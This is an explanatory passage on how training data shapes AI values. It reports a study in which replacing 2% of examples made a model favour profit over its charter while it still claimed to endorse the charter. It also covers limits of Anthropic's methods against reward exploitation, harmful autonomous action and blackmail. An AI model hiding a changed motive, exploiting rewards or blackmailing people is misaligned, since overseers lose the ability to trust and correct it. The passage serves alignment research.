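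The team trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of the charter documents, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In later tests where the motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the cheapest crew was picked over the charter's choice. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time.

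Bayes' rule helps to explain why so few examples mattered:

odds of charter over profit after training = odds before training × (probability of the examples under the charter ÷ probability of the examples under profit)

The other 8,028 examples are equally likely under both motives, so they favor neither. If each of the 164 conflicting examples were twice as likely under the profit motive, the odds would shift toward that motive by a factor of 2¹⁶⁴, or more than 10⁴⁹. Language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and this one still followed the charter sometimes. But the profit motive fits every example and the charter fits only 98%, so the result is less strange than it may seem when only 2% of the examples conflict. It is still a concern for developers, because real training may also reward the wrong motive occasionally.

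In conversation, the retrained model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether models could learn rules from documents when the later examples left those rules out. Five of the charter's clauses appeared in the examples, and two appeared only in the documents. The documents raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% on the largest model and from 26% to 37% on a smaller one. The gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them. In a second setting, which used a fictional programming language, fine-tuning on some rules made the models less likely to follow the others.

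The tasks were artificial, and most experiments used a single training run. The charter also consists partly of conventions, such as breaking ties by a crew's registry rank. A model can't work out such a rule from a general concern for fairness, so the experiment may understate how well reasons generalize when the right action follows from them. Baines and colleagues add that AI companies may have better methods than they have published.

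Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic can't rule out that Claude would take harmful action on its own in situations their tests miss. They don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards, and they have no systematic evidence about how well the methods will work as models become more capable. Training on advice can generalize better than training on similar scenarios and still fail in untested situations.

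### When firm rules are preferable

Claude's current constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, relies mainly on explanations but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes its reasoning that clear rules make behaviour predictable and easy to evaluate, but can lead to bad outcomes in situations nobody anticipated. Judgement can adapt to such situations and weigh competing considerations.

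However, good judgement depends on good values. In the constitution, Anthropic therefore tells Claude to put safety first when Claude's aims conflict, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic does this because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without detecting this. A firm rule limits the damage in that case, and it makes most sense where one wrong decision would do far more harm than many overcautious ones.

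Specific targets are also useful for narrow, well-understood faults. For example, Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly against a particular jailbreak, but they object to doing the same for blackmail because they see it as a symptom of a much broader failure. Kundu and colleagues' results suggest that specific targets also help with requirements that have little connection to any general principle, such as not insisting on an identity. Conventions like the charter's tie-break are similar, and developers probably have to demonstrate them.

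Even firm rules can benefit from an explanation. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the models that had learned only the rules misused their safety policies most often.
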